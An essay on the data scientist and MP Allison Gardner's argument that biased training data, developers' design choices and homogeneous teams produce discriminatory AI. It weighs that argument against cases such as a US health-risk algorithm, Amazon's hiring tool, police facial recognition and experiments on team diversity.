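# Allison Gardner on algorithmic bias and diversity in the AI workforce

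## Who Allison Gardner is and what the argument says

Allison Gardner is a British data scientist and Labour politician. UK Parliament's *Dr Allison Gardner* lists her as MP for Stoke-on-Trent South since 4 July 2024. Before her election she taught at Keele University, advised the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) on artificial intelligence, and co-founded the network Women Leading in AI. From 2018 she argued in talks, interviews and articles that AI systems discriminate partly because of the data they learn from and partly because the people who build them are too alike.

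The argument depends mainly on four terms. Algorithmic bias is systematic error or disadvantage that an automated system imposes on one group more than another. Gardner gave the imagined example of a heart-attack predictor that misses the attack when the patient is a Black woman. Training data are the past records from which a machine-learning system learns patterns, such as thousands of old heart traces, each with a doctor's diagnosis. A homogeneous team is a development team whose members are similar in sex, ethnicity and background, such as five white men from the same computer science course. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person, as when the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set school grades in England in 2020.

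### From biology to Parliament

Gardner came to AI from biology and teaching. According to Live Forever Club's *Allison Gardner*, a profile last updated in October 2023, she taught science and personal and social education in secondary schools for over 25 years and completed a PhD in molecular biology during that time. Her author page at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, lists the degree as Manchester, 2016. She told the Commons in the debate *Creative Industries* (2025) that her doctorate involved building a model, and she has described her background as analysing genomes to predict disease. She had therefore done some of the work she later criticised, which mattered to how she presented herself in policy debates.

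At Keele she taught bioinformatics (the computer analysis of biological data), ran the science foundation year, and later directed a degree apprenticeship in data science. She was also a councillor in Newcastle-under-Lyme. While teaching, she joined the group drafting P7003, a standard on algorithmic bias from the engineers' association IEEE, according to JUMP's speaker biography, *Allison Gardner*. By March 2022, according to the Institute of Science and Technology, she was working with NICE on an advisory service that dealt with AI policy across several regulators, and by October 2023 she was NICE's Senior Scientific Adviser for AI.

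Gardner narrowly won her seat in the 2024 election, with 14,221 votes and a majority of 627 (UK Parliament, *Allison Gardner Elections won*). By January 2025 she sat on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and co-chaired the all-party parliamentary group on AI.

### Why Gardner founded Women Leading in AI

The network began as a conference. Gardner had met the other two founders, Ivana Bartoletti and Reema Patel, through the Fabian Society, a left-wing think-tank. Bartoletti was a privacy expert, and Patel worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. By 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru were showing how biased AI systems could be, and people around Westminster were discussing regulation. Gardner recalled in an interview, Response-ability.tech's *Dr Allison Gardiner* (the title misspells her surname), that she "got a little mad"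 because many of the policy people talking about AI did not understand it.

Gardner says they were wrong to treat bias as a matter of data alone and to accept the "black box" account of AI, according to which nobody can explain why a system gave the answer it did.

Both mistakes are convenient for developers. If only the data are at fault, a company can clean its dataset and declare the problem solved. In 2020 Gardner was still meeting sellers who advertised a "fully de-biased dataset". If nobody can explain a system, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for what it does. Gardner argued that developers can explain AI, and that the policy people needed to hear from somebody who built machine-learning models. Bartoletti suggested they do something about it, and they decided on a conference with "just women's voices".

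The event took place on 22 May 2018 at the London School of Economics. Gardner organised it and Bartoletti chaired it, according to an attendee's account, Jersey Finance's *Meet the female leaders and influencers of artificial intelligence*. The account suggests that the data-centred view was firmly established even among people who attended. The attendee asked whether AI should have to reflect the diversity of its users, but the practical advice to organisations planning to use AI opened with "one absolute truth", that everything starts with the data.

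Interest was greater than the founders had expected, and the conference became a roughly annual event with free entry. Gardner insisted that the network was not party political. She and Patel were both councillors with contacts across the parties, and the founders used those contacts to reach a Commons select committee and the all-party group on AI, which Gardner later co-chaired. In 2019 the network launched ten principles of responsible AI in Parliament. Best Practice AI's *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI* describes the room as packed.

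### The statements and their dates

No statement by Gardner on AI from 2017 is known, so the chronology starts with the May 2018 conference. Her next dated appearance is in Cooley's *AI Conference* (2018), a proposed agenda that places her on an ethics panel on 3 October 2018, in a session on "ethics, bias and diversity". The agenda gives the subject but doesn't record what she said about it.

The earliest detailed statement of the argument is a talk Gardner gave at Microsoft Reactor London, an events venue. Toni Sekinah covered it for the trade publication DataIQ in an undated article, *Symptoms and solutions to machine learning bias*. Gardner mentioned that Amazon had scrapped a recruitment tool, so she spoke after Reuters broke that story in October 2018. The most likely date is in or shortly before February 2019. *Dr Allison Gardner*, a profile from Finding Ada, an organisation that promotes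 women in science and technology, lists a Microsoft blog post of 21 February 2019 called "6 learnings from our ethics in AI meetup". The meetup may have been the same event as the talk, but this is an inference, since the post's title mentions neither Gardner nor the venue.

In July 2019 Gardner joined a panel at Chatham House, the international affairs institute, where she said that women "are most likely to be negatively affected" by biased AI, according to Keele University's *Keele academic discusses women and AI at Chatham House*. Horton's podcast *Undercurrents Summer Special* (2019) followed on 8 August. In it, she and Horton discussed how to prevent bias and why men still dominate the technology industry.

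The Response-ability.tech interview is the fullest single source for her views. She gave it during the first Covid-19 lockdown, ahead of a conference on anthropology and technology, and Finding Ada dates the written version to 6 July 2020. In August 2020, the Home Office suspended an algorithm that sorted visa applications, campaigners won an appeal over police facial recognition in South Wales, and students protested against the grading algorithm. Gardner responded in September with *Don't write off government algorithms*, an article in The Conversation that is more favourable than readers might expect from its timing.

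Gardner, Smith and colleagues (2021) addressed the argument to funders of AI research in *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI*. The paper appeared online on 13 June 2021, and its co-authors included people from the Health Foundation and the Royal Statistical Society. It is the most carefully worded of the main statements of the argument, and the only one published in an academic journal.

After that Gardner mostly developed the same themes. She presented the funding proposals at the Royal Statistical Society's seminar *Ethical Funding in AI* on 11 October 2021, and again at the Institute of Science and Technology on Wednesday 23 March 2022 (the year is inferred from the weekday). Keele University's *Keele Research Repository* also lists a conference paper from October 2021 that she co-wrote on barriers to fairness in digital technology. She also gave a keynote on AI in public services for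 Socitm, a society for people who work in public-sector technology, probably in October 2020 or October 2021. Adams, in *Socitm presentation*, gives the month but not the year, but the event was virtual and the entry was last updated in June 2022.

### The argument in five steps

Gardner never set the argument out as a numbered chain. Assembled from these statements, it runs as follows.

1. The records from which AI systems learn carry past discrimination, and they have gaps where some groups should be.
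2. People shape a system as much as data do, because people choose the problem, the data, the features and the tests.
3. Homogeneous teams overlook harms to people unlike themselves.
4. Wide use of algorithms, together with public trust in them, spreads the harm and entrenches it.
5. Therefore both the workforce that builds AI and the rules that govern it must change.

Gardner's examples of bias in the data came mostly from medicine. She told Response-ability.tech that conference audiences still looked surprised to hear that men and women can produce different heart traces, and that much of the underlying research had relied on male animals. A diagnostic tool built on such research has the same shortage of data on females. A hospital may also buy a system whose makers collected their data in a different town with a different population.

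Gardner thought policy people were overlooking the role of human choices. The best list of those choices comes from Jisc, the digital services body for UK universities, in a listener's summary of the Socitm keynote. Somebody frames the question, decides which data to use, cleans them, selects features, sets weightings, picks an algorithm and a measure of success, and then decides how to deploy the result and judge it. Feature selection shows why these choices are more than routine. A feature is any recorded attribute, such as age, address or blood group. A model with too many features tends to overfit, meaning that it finds patterns in noise, so developers try to use as few as they can and have to decide which facts about a person to include.

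Developers also choose how to measure success. If 95 of 100 patients are healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate but finds none of the sick. Gardner wanted developers to ask first whether the problem they had picked was itself biased, and what problems they were "not even thinking to address".

Gardner argues that people notice the problems they know, so a team of similar people will share the same blind spots and miss faults before the system goes into use. She has made this claim more strongly at some times than at others. In the 2020 interview she called diversity "one of the fundamental reasons why we have had the errors", and said that people had traced many biased systems back to teams without enough women or ethnic minorities. In Sekinah's account of the Reactor talk, a lack of diversity among developers "can lead to" unconscious bias. In the 2021 paper, Gardner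 and her co-authors are more guarded still, writing that the industry's lack of diversity is "often referred to" as a root cause, which reports a common opinion without quite endorsing it.

She told Response-ability.tech that the teams came to be this way because men pushed out women, who were among the early programmers, as the field turned into "a safe space for a certain type of male". She thought the question to answer was why women leave, and that schemes to encourage women into computing did not address it.

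A design fault in an algorithm becomes a social problem when people trust the system and it is used widely. Gardner told the Reactor audience that there is evidence that people believe algorithms are 100% accurate and trust them over human judgement, though the systems are often no better than people, "just cheaper and quicker". Staff who believe this will tend to defer to the algorithm, and the people affected may not know that one was used. She feared that inequality would become embedded in public systems, where nobody could see it and it would be very hard to remove, and she said that in health care "people will die if it's not right".

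Gardner concludes by calling for a more diverse workforce and for regulation. The case for a more diverse workforce depends on the claim that homogeneous teams overlook harms. The case for regulation would hold even if the makeup of the development team made no difference, because biased records, unexamined design choices and misplaced public trust would be reason enough to want audits and impact assessments.

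At the Reactor, Gardner asked universities and software companies to recruit students and staff who represent society, and she also called for regulation, audits and citizens' panels. By July 2020 she sounded tired of persuasion. She said of the struggle to change computing's male culture that "we're not going to win it", and her emphasis shifted to money and law. She proposed that grant applicants be required to show how they will prevent discrimination, and that services using AI carry a public label.

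### What Gardner thought AI was good for

Gardner wanted AI to be used, above all in medicine. She told the Reactor audience that image recognition could help detect cancerous growths. In the 2020 interview, she said she expected algorithms to make it easier to treat patients with several conditions and to tailor treatment to the individual. She was also interested in work on predicting local peaks of Covid-19 up to a week ahead, which would allow an early local lockdown.

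Her enthusiasm was qualified even here. She described an algorithm that diagnosed childhood diseases better than junior doctors but not better than senior ones. Juniors who followed it would improve at once, but they might never become as good as the seniors because they would stop at the algorithm's level.

Her position on government use of algorithms seems to have softened, or at least become more specific. Sekinah reported that she wanted to "press the pause button" on algorithms, especially in the public sector. In the September 2020 article, she instead distinguished uses she would encourage from those she would not. She praised a Glasgow trial of street lights that respond to noise, air pollution and footfall, a Liverpool project meant to cut ambulance journey times by up to 40%, and National Grid's use of AI and drones to inspect 7,200 miles of overhead power lines. She also credited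 AI with halving enforcement visits to garages that carry out MOT tests, the UK's compulsory vehicle inspections, by identifying the centres most likely to be underperforming.

Most of these systems deal with lamps, traffic and cables, and none is used to assess members of the public who have applied for something, as happens when AI is used to award grades or decide visas. Gardner held that the technology was not yet good enough for such high-risk cases and wrote that "sometimes AI should not be a solution."

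## How biased data and design choices produce discrimination

Gardner's first two premises are that training data reflect past discrimination and have gaps, and that developers' choices shape a system as much as the data do. She supported them with cases from health care, hiring, policing, university admissions and child protection. Bias arises in different ways across these cases, and a fix for one kind can be useless against another.

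Most cases of bias arise in one of four ways. The data may record past discrimination. If a firm rarely promoted women, a model trained on its promotions will learn to rate women lower. The data may also underrepresent some groups, as when developers train a skin-cancer detector mostly on pale skin. Developers may choose a bad proxy, measuring something convenient instead of what they care about. Lastly, events may be reported unequally. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, they will record more crime there even if people in both districts offend equally often.

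Discriminatory records and groups missing from the data are relevant to Gardner's premise about data. A bad proxy is relevant to her premise about human choices, because a developer chooses it. Unequal reporting is relevant to both, because the records are misleading only when someone treats reports of events as the events themselves.

### Spending in place of illness

The best-documented case is a US health-risk algorithm that Gardner and colleagues described in their 2021 paper. Hospitals use it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, along with their medical records and costs. The algorithm worked like this:

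1. It took a patient's insurance claims for one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs. It did not take race.
2. From these it predicted what the patient's care would cost in the following year.
3. It ranked patients by that prediction. The hospital automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

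The algorithm forecast spending fairly. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995. But the hospital wanted to find sick people, and spending is a poor measure of sickness when some people get less care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to mistrust and bias in dealings with doctors.

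A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

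A score R is unbiased for an outcome Y if E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], meaning that Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. By this test, the algorithm was nearly unbiased for cost but biased for health.

Doctors corrected little of this. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

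Gardner and colleagues overstated the result when they wrote that once the algorithm was modified "to remove health costs the racial bias was eliminated." When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer then tried predicting an index that still included cost but combined it with health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The summary that *Science* printed with the article uses the word "eliminates," which may be the source of the error.

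The 2021 paper also calls cost a "feature". Past costs were among the features, but the bias came from the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. A developer who removed past costs from the inputs but still predicted cost could expect much the same problem. The paper applies the figure of 200 million people to this tool, but that figure covers all tools of this kind.

These slips don't weaken Gardner's argument, and the original study supports her second premise better than her summary of it does. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. The developer's choice to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost therefore nearly doubled the share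 of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues called the choice of label "perhaps the single most important decision" in developing a prediction algorithm.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, looked for a way to catch the problem early. It applied a measure named AEquity to the same cost example and reported that a balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the label that minimised the bias.

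Design choices can also do harm even when they don't stem from past discrimination. Gardner and colleagues cite an algorithm that Stanford Medicine used to decide which staff should get Covid-19 vaccines first. It ranked senior doctors with little patient contact above junior doctors who were treating Covid patients, because the juniors were young and had no assigned location. Stanford apologised and changed its policy.

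### Hiring tools that learned from men's CVs

Amazon's recruitment tool is the usual example of a system that learned from biased historical data. Amazon began the work in 2014 and had disbanded the team by early 2017. The public account comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters story based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

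The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The CVs covered ten years and came mostly from men. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but had no guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways.

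The Amazon case supports the premise about data, although the CVs were those that people had submitted, so the imbalance reflects who applied as well as anything Amazon did. The case involves both past discrimination in the industry and women missing from the data.

Gardner said that Amazon scrapped its recruiting tool when it was found to be biased against women. But Dastin reported that Amazon knew about the bias by 2015 and continued with the tool. He also reported that it recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random, and that executives eventually lost hope in it. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

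Newer evidence on hiring is suggestive but more limited. Bano and Zowghi (2026) describe their 2025 recruitment simulation, which tested GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot on 300 candidate profiles for four software engineering roles. Both models favoured male profiles, especially for senior roles. These models learned from general text rather than one employer's files, so deleting a bad batch of CVs would not remove the bias. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4, and the result may not apply to current models.

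Bano and Zowghi also mention a US lawsuit against Workday, whose hiring software many large employers use. The suit alleges that the company's AI screening tools discriminated by age, disability and race. Workday denies this, and the case was still open in August 2026. The allegation alone does not establish that the tools were biased or how any bias arose.

### Faces missing from the data

In Sekinah's account, Gardner credited Joy Buolamwini with realising that facial recognition software is often not taught to recognise Black faces. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products on a different task, guessing a person's sex from a photograph rather than identifying the person. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no product misclassified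 more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

They also examined two standard collections of faces that researchers use to compare systems. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a product can score very well on a collection like that while failing badly on darker-skinned women. These were not the companies' own training data, so a shortage of darker-skinned faces in training is a likely but unproven cause of the errors.

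These figures are also historical and should not be quoted as the error rates of current products. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a recent UK test of the facial recognition software used with the Police National Database. Police use the software to compare a still image, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month.

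The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and can leave out any match below a set threshold. The laboratory ran searches for people who were not in its test database, so any match was false. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a gap that an average for all Black people would have hidden. A person whose custody photograph comes up by mistake may become a suspect.

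At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches for any group, but it missed more people who were in the database. It found 99.0% of them at 0.8 but only 91.9% at 0.9, where the figure for Black people was 86.9%. Choosing between these settings is the kind of human decision Gardner had in mind. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives the success rate at the setting police use as over 99%, which on the laboratory's figures implies a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

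According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces complained that a more accurate version of a facial recognition system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep using the version with known bias.

The test cannot show whether a shortage of faces from some groups explains all this. The laboratory's own database was balanced, with about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and ethnic group, so a shortage there is not the explanation. A shortage in the maker's training data could explain it, but the laboratory tested the software's results, not how the maker trained it.

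The faces police choose to search for also matter. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to reflect arrest numbers, their share fell to 9%, while White men's share rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias.

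Some of this can be fixed. The software was an old version, and its maker told Biometric Update that later upgrades had "significantly minimized bias" (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on that product reports that, at some settings, accuracy was high and did not differ significantly between groups.

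*Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, from Science & Technology in Policing, summarises a separate test of a live system for scanning people on camera. That test likewise found no statistically significant differences at two of the three thresholds considered, which does not mean there were no differences. In the police database test, which had 401 volunteers, the false-match rate at a threshold of 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, but the gap was too small to count as significant.

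By November 2026, the police inspectorate had found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian story. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, not evidence.

A more tentative example of missing groups is QCovid, a model of the risk of dying from Covid-19 that UK advisers used to set vaccine priorities. Gardner and colleagues cite one adviser's warning that it probably underestimated the risk to people with rare diseases. The data may also have been misleading because some vulnerable people were shielding at home and were never exposed to the virus. Gardner and colleagues say that nobody had verified this bias.

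### Fraud checks on university applicants

Gardner told her Reactor audience that Black applicants to UK universities were 21 times more likely to have their applications investigated for fraud. That figure is correct. According to The Boar's *UCAS denies "racial profiling" and reaffirms "transparent" services* (2018), UCAS, the national admissions service, investigated one in 102 Black applicants and one in 2,146 White British applicants. In May 2018, Busby (2018) reported a figure of 22 times, based on newer data, in *Ucas admits failures after new data reveals black students more likely*.

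Whether this is algorithmic bias depends on what part software played. The rates below are calculated from the counts UCAS published for 2013 to 2017.

| How the application was flagged | Black applicants | White applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All routes | 1.03% | 0.047% | 22 |
| Fraud-detection software | 0.47% | 0.011% | 43 |
| Software comparing personal statements | 0.32% | 0.013% | 24 |
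| Alerts, mostly from universities | 0.22% | 0.020% | 11 |

The two programs produced about two-thirds of all flags and three-quarters of those on Black applicants. Flags raised by people also showed a large gap between ethnic groups, even though universities had no information about ethnicity when they raised their concerns.

The fraud software compared details such as name, address and date of birth with a file of past cases. It did not use ethnicity or nationality. The file included old applications that UCAS had flagged but never cleared, so an unresolved suspicion about one person could count against a later applicant who shared some of their details. UCAS thought this could be contributing to the gap but said it could not definitively explain the gap. For the 2019 admissions cycle, UCAS cleaned the file and limited it to six years of data.

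UCAS cancelled about 41% of flagged applications from Black applicants and 34% of those from White applicants. This is some evidence against bias in the flagging. If UCAS had flagged Black applicants on weaker grounds, it should have cancelled a smaller share of their flagged applications. But the figures don't prove fraud, because one of the most common reasons for cancelling was that the applicant had not supplied the information UCAS asked for.

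The case best fits unequal reporting, in which past suspicions served as a proxy for actual fraud. It is a weak example of biased training data because UCAS says the fraud software applies fixed rules rather than learning from examples.

### Child-welfare screening

Gardner also criticised an open-source algorithm, developed by academics, that helps decide whether a report of child abuse should lead to a home visit. Sekinah does not name the algorithm. It may be the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which best fits the description and which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, began using in 2016.

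Gardner objected that "rich people don't get reported", so the tool would disproportionately remove poorer children from their homes. Virginia Eubanks gave good grounds for this objection in *Automating Inequality* (2018). She pointed out that the Allegheny tool predicted whether somebody would report the child again, or whether the authorities would place the child in foster care, as proxies for abuse. If neighbours and officials watch poor families more closely, both measures will overstate the danger to poor children. Obermeyer and colleagues make the same point about policing algorithms, which predict recorded crime and so reflect the extra scrutiny that some groups receive.

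But Gardner went further and said the evidence shows "no class or ethnic difference as to who neglects and abuses their children." The main US evidence contradicts this on class. To avoid the reporting problem, the government's Fourth National Incidence Study of Child Abuse and Neglect (2010) collected descriptions from teachers, doctors, police officers and other professionals of every child they believed was being mistreated, including those nobody had reported to the authorities. Children in poor households were more than three times as likely as other children to suffer abuse and about seven times as likely to suffer neglect. Gardner had more support on ethnicity, since earlier rounds of the study found no significant racial differences, but the 2010 round found higher rates for Black children in some categories.

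Professionals have biases too, and these probably explain some of the gap. They may see more of poor families, and may call something neglect in a poor home that they would excuse in a rich one. Poverty can also look like neglect when a child is cold or badly fed. But to explain the whole gap, professionals would have to pick up neglect in poor families seven times as readily as in others, which is hard to believe when teachers see children of every class.

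A tool can treat poor families unfairly by exaggerating a real difference, so Gardner didn't need the stronger claim. The way to check is to measure how far reports differ from actual harm.

### Which cases support the premises

The health-risk algorithm is the strongest case, and it mainly supports the premise about human choices. Amazon's tool is good evidence that a model can reproduce past male dominance, though the account of it relies on anonymous sources. The face tests establish large differences in accuracy but not their cause. The UCAS figures and the child-welfare tool show why records of suspicion are risky data, but neither proves as much as Gardner suggested. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, is largely about what counts as fair.

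Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed for a different reason from the other examples. It began producing hate speech because users deliberately fed it abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it in under 24 hours. Microsoft had not protected the system from manipulation, and more representative training data would not have prevented the failure.

As for Gardner's claim about undiverse teams, none of the sources on these cases documents the sex or ethnic make-up of the team that built the system. Dastin comes closest, reporting that Amazon's Edinburgh team grew to about a dozen people, but does not say who they were, and Amazon did not publish the gender breakdown of its technical staff. In the health case, it would be difficult to blame one team, because Obermeyer and colleagues found that predicting cost was the industry standard and that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built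 similar algorithms.

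## Whether homogeneous teams cause biased systems

The published accounts of these failures leave out who built the systems, so they cannot test Gardner's third premise, that homogeneous teams overlook harms to people unlike themselves. The premise also runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- The prejudice claim: developers build their own biases into a system.
- The oversight claim: a team of similar people fails to notice faults that a more varied team would catch.
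- The narrow-problems claim: a team of similar people chooses to work on too small a range of problems.

Gardner made all three claims. At the Reactor, she said that human decision-making "can inject bias at the start", and Sekinah reports that she linked this to developers' unconscious bias. She and her colleagues made the claim about oversight in the 2021 funding paper, where they discuss why organisations deploy biased systems "before faults are spotted". On the range of problems that teams consider, she told Response-ability.tech that with diverse teams "you're going to think of more problems that you can solve".

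She said in that interview that people had traced many biased systems back to undiverse teams, but the claim is hard to check because she named no investigation that had done so. She had just mentioned Buolamwini and Gebru, but their study tested finished products, not the teams that built them. The funding paper's more cautious wording is easier to defend, though it gives no reference either.

The view that undiverse teams caused biased systems was common. In April 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, published a report on AI's "diversity crisis", which noted that only 18% of authors at leading AI conferences were women. According to Fortune (2019), the report put women at 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. The researchers believed that "a more diverse set of eyeballs" could fix systems that work badly for some groups.

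### An experiment on 400 engineers

The best test of the prejudice claim comes from researchers at Columbia University. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which about 400 machine-learning engineers did the same job. About 80% were students on a university bootcamp, who did it as graded homework. The rest were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years' experience. (The summary puts the freelancers at 60 people and 20% of the total, which doesn't fit 400 engineers.) Men made up 71% of the engineers. By ethnicity, 52% were East Asian, 28% White, 15% Indian and only about 5% Black or Latino.

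Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths ability from the kind of details found on a job application, and applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. These people had taken a standard maths test, so the researchers could compare 8.2 million predictions with real scores. They also fed the algorithms pairs of candidates identical except for sex, to see whether the prediction changed.

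The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received training data with realistic gaps in who had been sampled, and another received data without those gaps. A third received the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received both of these and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample. Within each group, they also varied the rewards for doing well.

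Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with better data produced less biased predictions, and about a third of that benefit came from working harder. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of ethnic minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code than other engineers. The test measured unconscious associations between gender and careers.

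This counts against the prejudice claim, because if developers' biases passed straight into their code, the people who showed the least bias on the test should have written the fairest algorithms. But failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. With only about 20 Black or Latino engineers in the sample, the study could easily have missed a real difference between them and the others, although the comparison between men and women is more reliable.

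The experiment also left out some of the choices that Gardner worried about most, because the researchers supplied the problem, the data and the outcome to predict. In the US health-risk algorithm, the damaging decision was to predict cost instead of illness, and no engineer in this experiment had to make a decision like that. Since the engineers didn't choose the problem either, the experiment can't test the narrow-problems claim.

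One result does favour mixed teams. Prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender, so two men's algorithms were more likely to make similar errors. Averaging predictions across demographic groups improved performance.

A little algebra shows how far this helps. Suppose every engineer's algorithm underestimates women's scores by the same amount b, because all of them learned from the same flawed data. Each algorithm also makes errors of its own, with variance s², and the correlation between two engineers' own errors is r. The average of their two predictions then has an expected squared error of

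b² + s²(1 + r)/2.

If two engineers' prediction errors are perfectly correlated, averaging their predictions doesn't improve accuracy. If the errors are uncorrelated, as they might be for a man and a woman, averaging halves the variance of the error. Mixing the team therefore makes predictions more accurate, but it doesn't remove a bias that everyone inherited from the data.

The "teams" were also only averages of algorithms that people had written separately. Nobody pointed out faults to a colleague, which is what the oversight claim is mostly about.

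VentureBeat, a technology news site, first reported this result under a headline that called white men the worst at reducing AI bias, and later corrected the headline. Even in the corrected article, VentureBeat concluded that diverse teams reduce "compounding biases", but the researchers' finding was about compounding errors.

### Whether mixed groups notice more

In a newer experiment, reported in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) paired 54 software students at random and asked each pair to work together to rate 24 proposed features of an AI system for approving loans. Eight features would make the system fairer, eight risked making it unfair and eight were neutral. One of the risky features would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. A rating of 4 meant high priority and a rating of 1 meant the feature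 should not go ahead. The researchers compared 13 pairs that had at least one LGBTQ member with 14 pairs that had none.

| Average per pair | With an LGBTQ member | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Both combined (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair features rejected or unfair ones given top priority (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

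The paper's title overstates the result. The diverse pairs rejected more of the unfair features but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones, and the combined scores were close. The sample was too small for significance tests. The researchers decided to compare the pairs by sexual orientation only after the task, because it divided them about evenly.

The averages are also slightly inconsistent with the number of ratings. Converted back into counts, they give 225 ratings for the 14 non-diverse pairs, who can only have made 224, and 207 for the diverse pairs, who should have made 208. If the error is in the bottom row, the correct averages are 2.23 for the diverse pairs and 2.21 for the others, and the diverse pairs' small advantage disappears.

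There is much more evidence on people who rate AI output for harm, a job close to testing. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 raters, balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57.

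These differences are real but small. Replacing a man with a woman on a testing team would only slightly raise the chance that somebody objects to a given image. The gaps also narrowed, to 0.52 and 0.53, when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, so people can apparently anticipate some reactions they don't share. But some groups did have a distinct view. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, and a team without anyone like them could well miss what they see.

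Gardner explained oversight by saying that people notice the problems they know. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher harm scores than men, but another result fits this explanation poorly. The researchers measured the gap between how harmful raters found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it, then compared women's gap with men's. The comparison gave almost the same result after they removed 350 sexual and gender-related images. The researchers would have expected it to change if women's higher scores came from sensitivity to how images showed their own gender.

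Studies of text suggest that labels depend far more on the text than on who labels it. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), 92% of the variation in whether people labelled tweets as sexist came from the tweets. The remaining 8% included both the annotators' demographics and unexplained error. The annotators' sex made no significant difference, but their ethnicity did.

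*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers social media posts about US elections, found that political ideology influenced labels more than any other demographic factor. The influence was modest, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and applied to one label, "speculation". A team mixed by sex and ethnicity could still share the same politics.

Practitioners are more confident than these numbers warrant. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, interviewed 25 people working on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. One said that a team lacking diversity "has a greater chance of building systems with cognitive bias". But the study did not measure outcomes. The interviews were not anonymous, and nobody mentioned conflict in diverse teams, although other studies have found it. In *Bias Smells in AI Software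 Development* (2026), practitioners also treated a team of similar people as a warning sign, and stressed that diversity means more than demographics.

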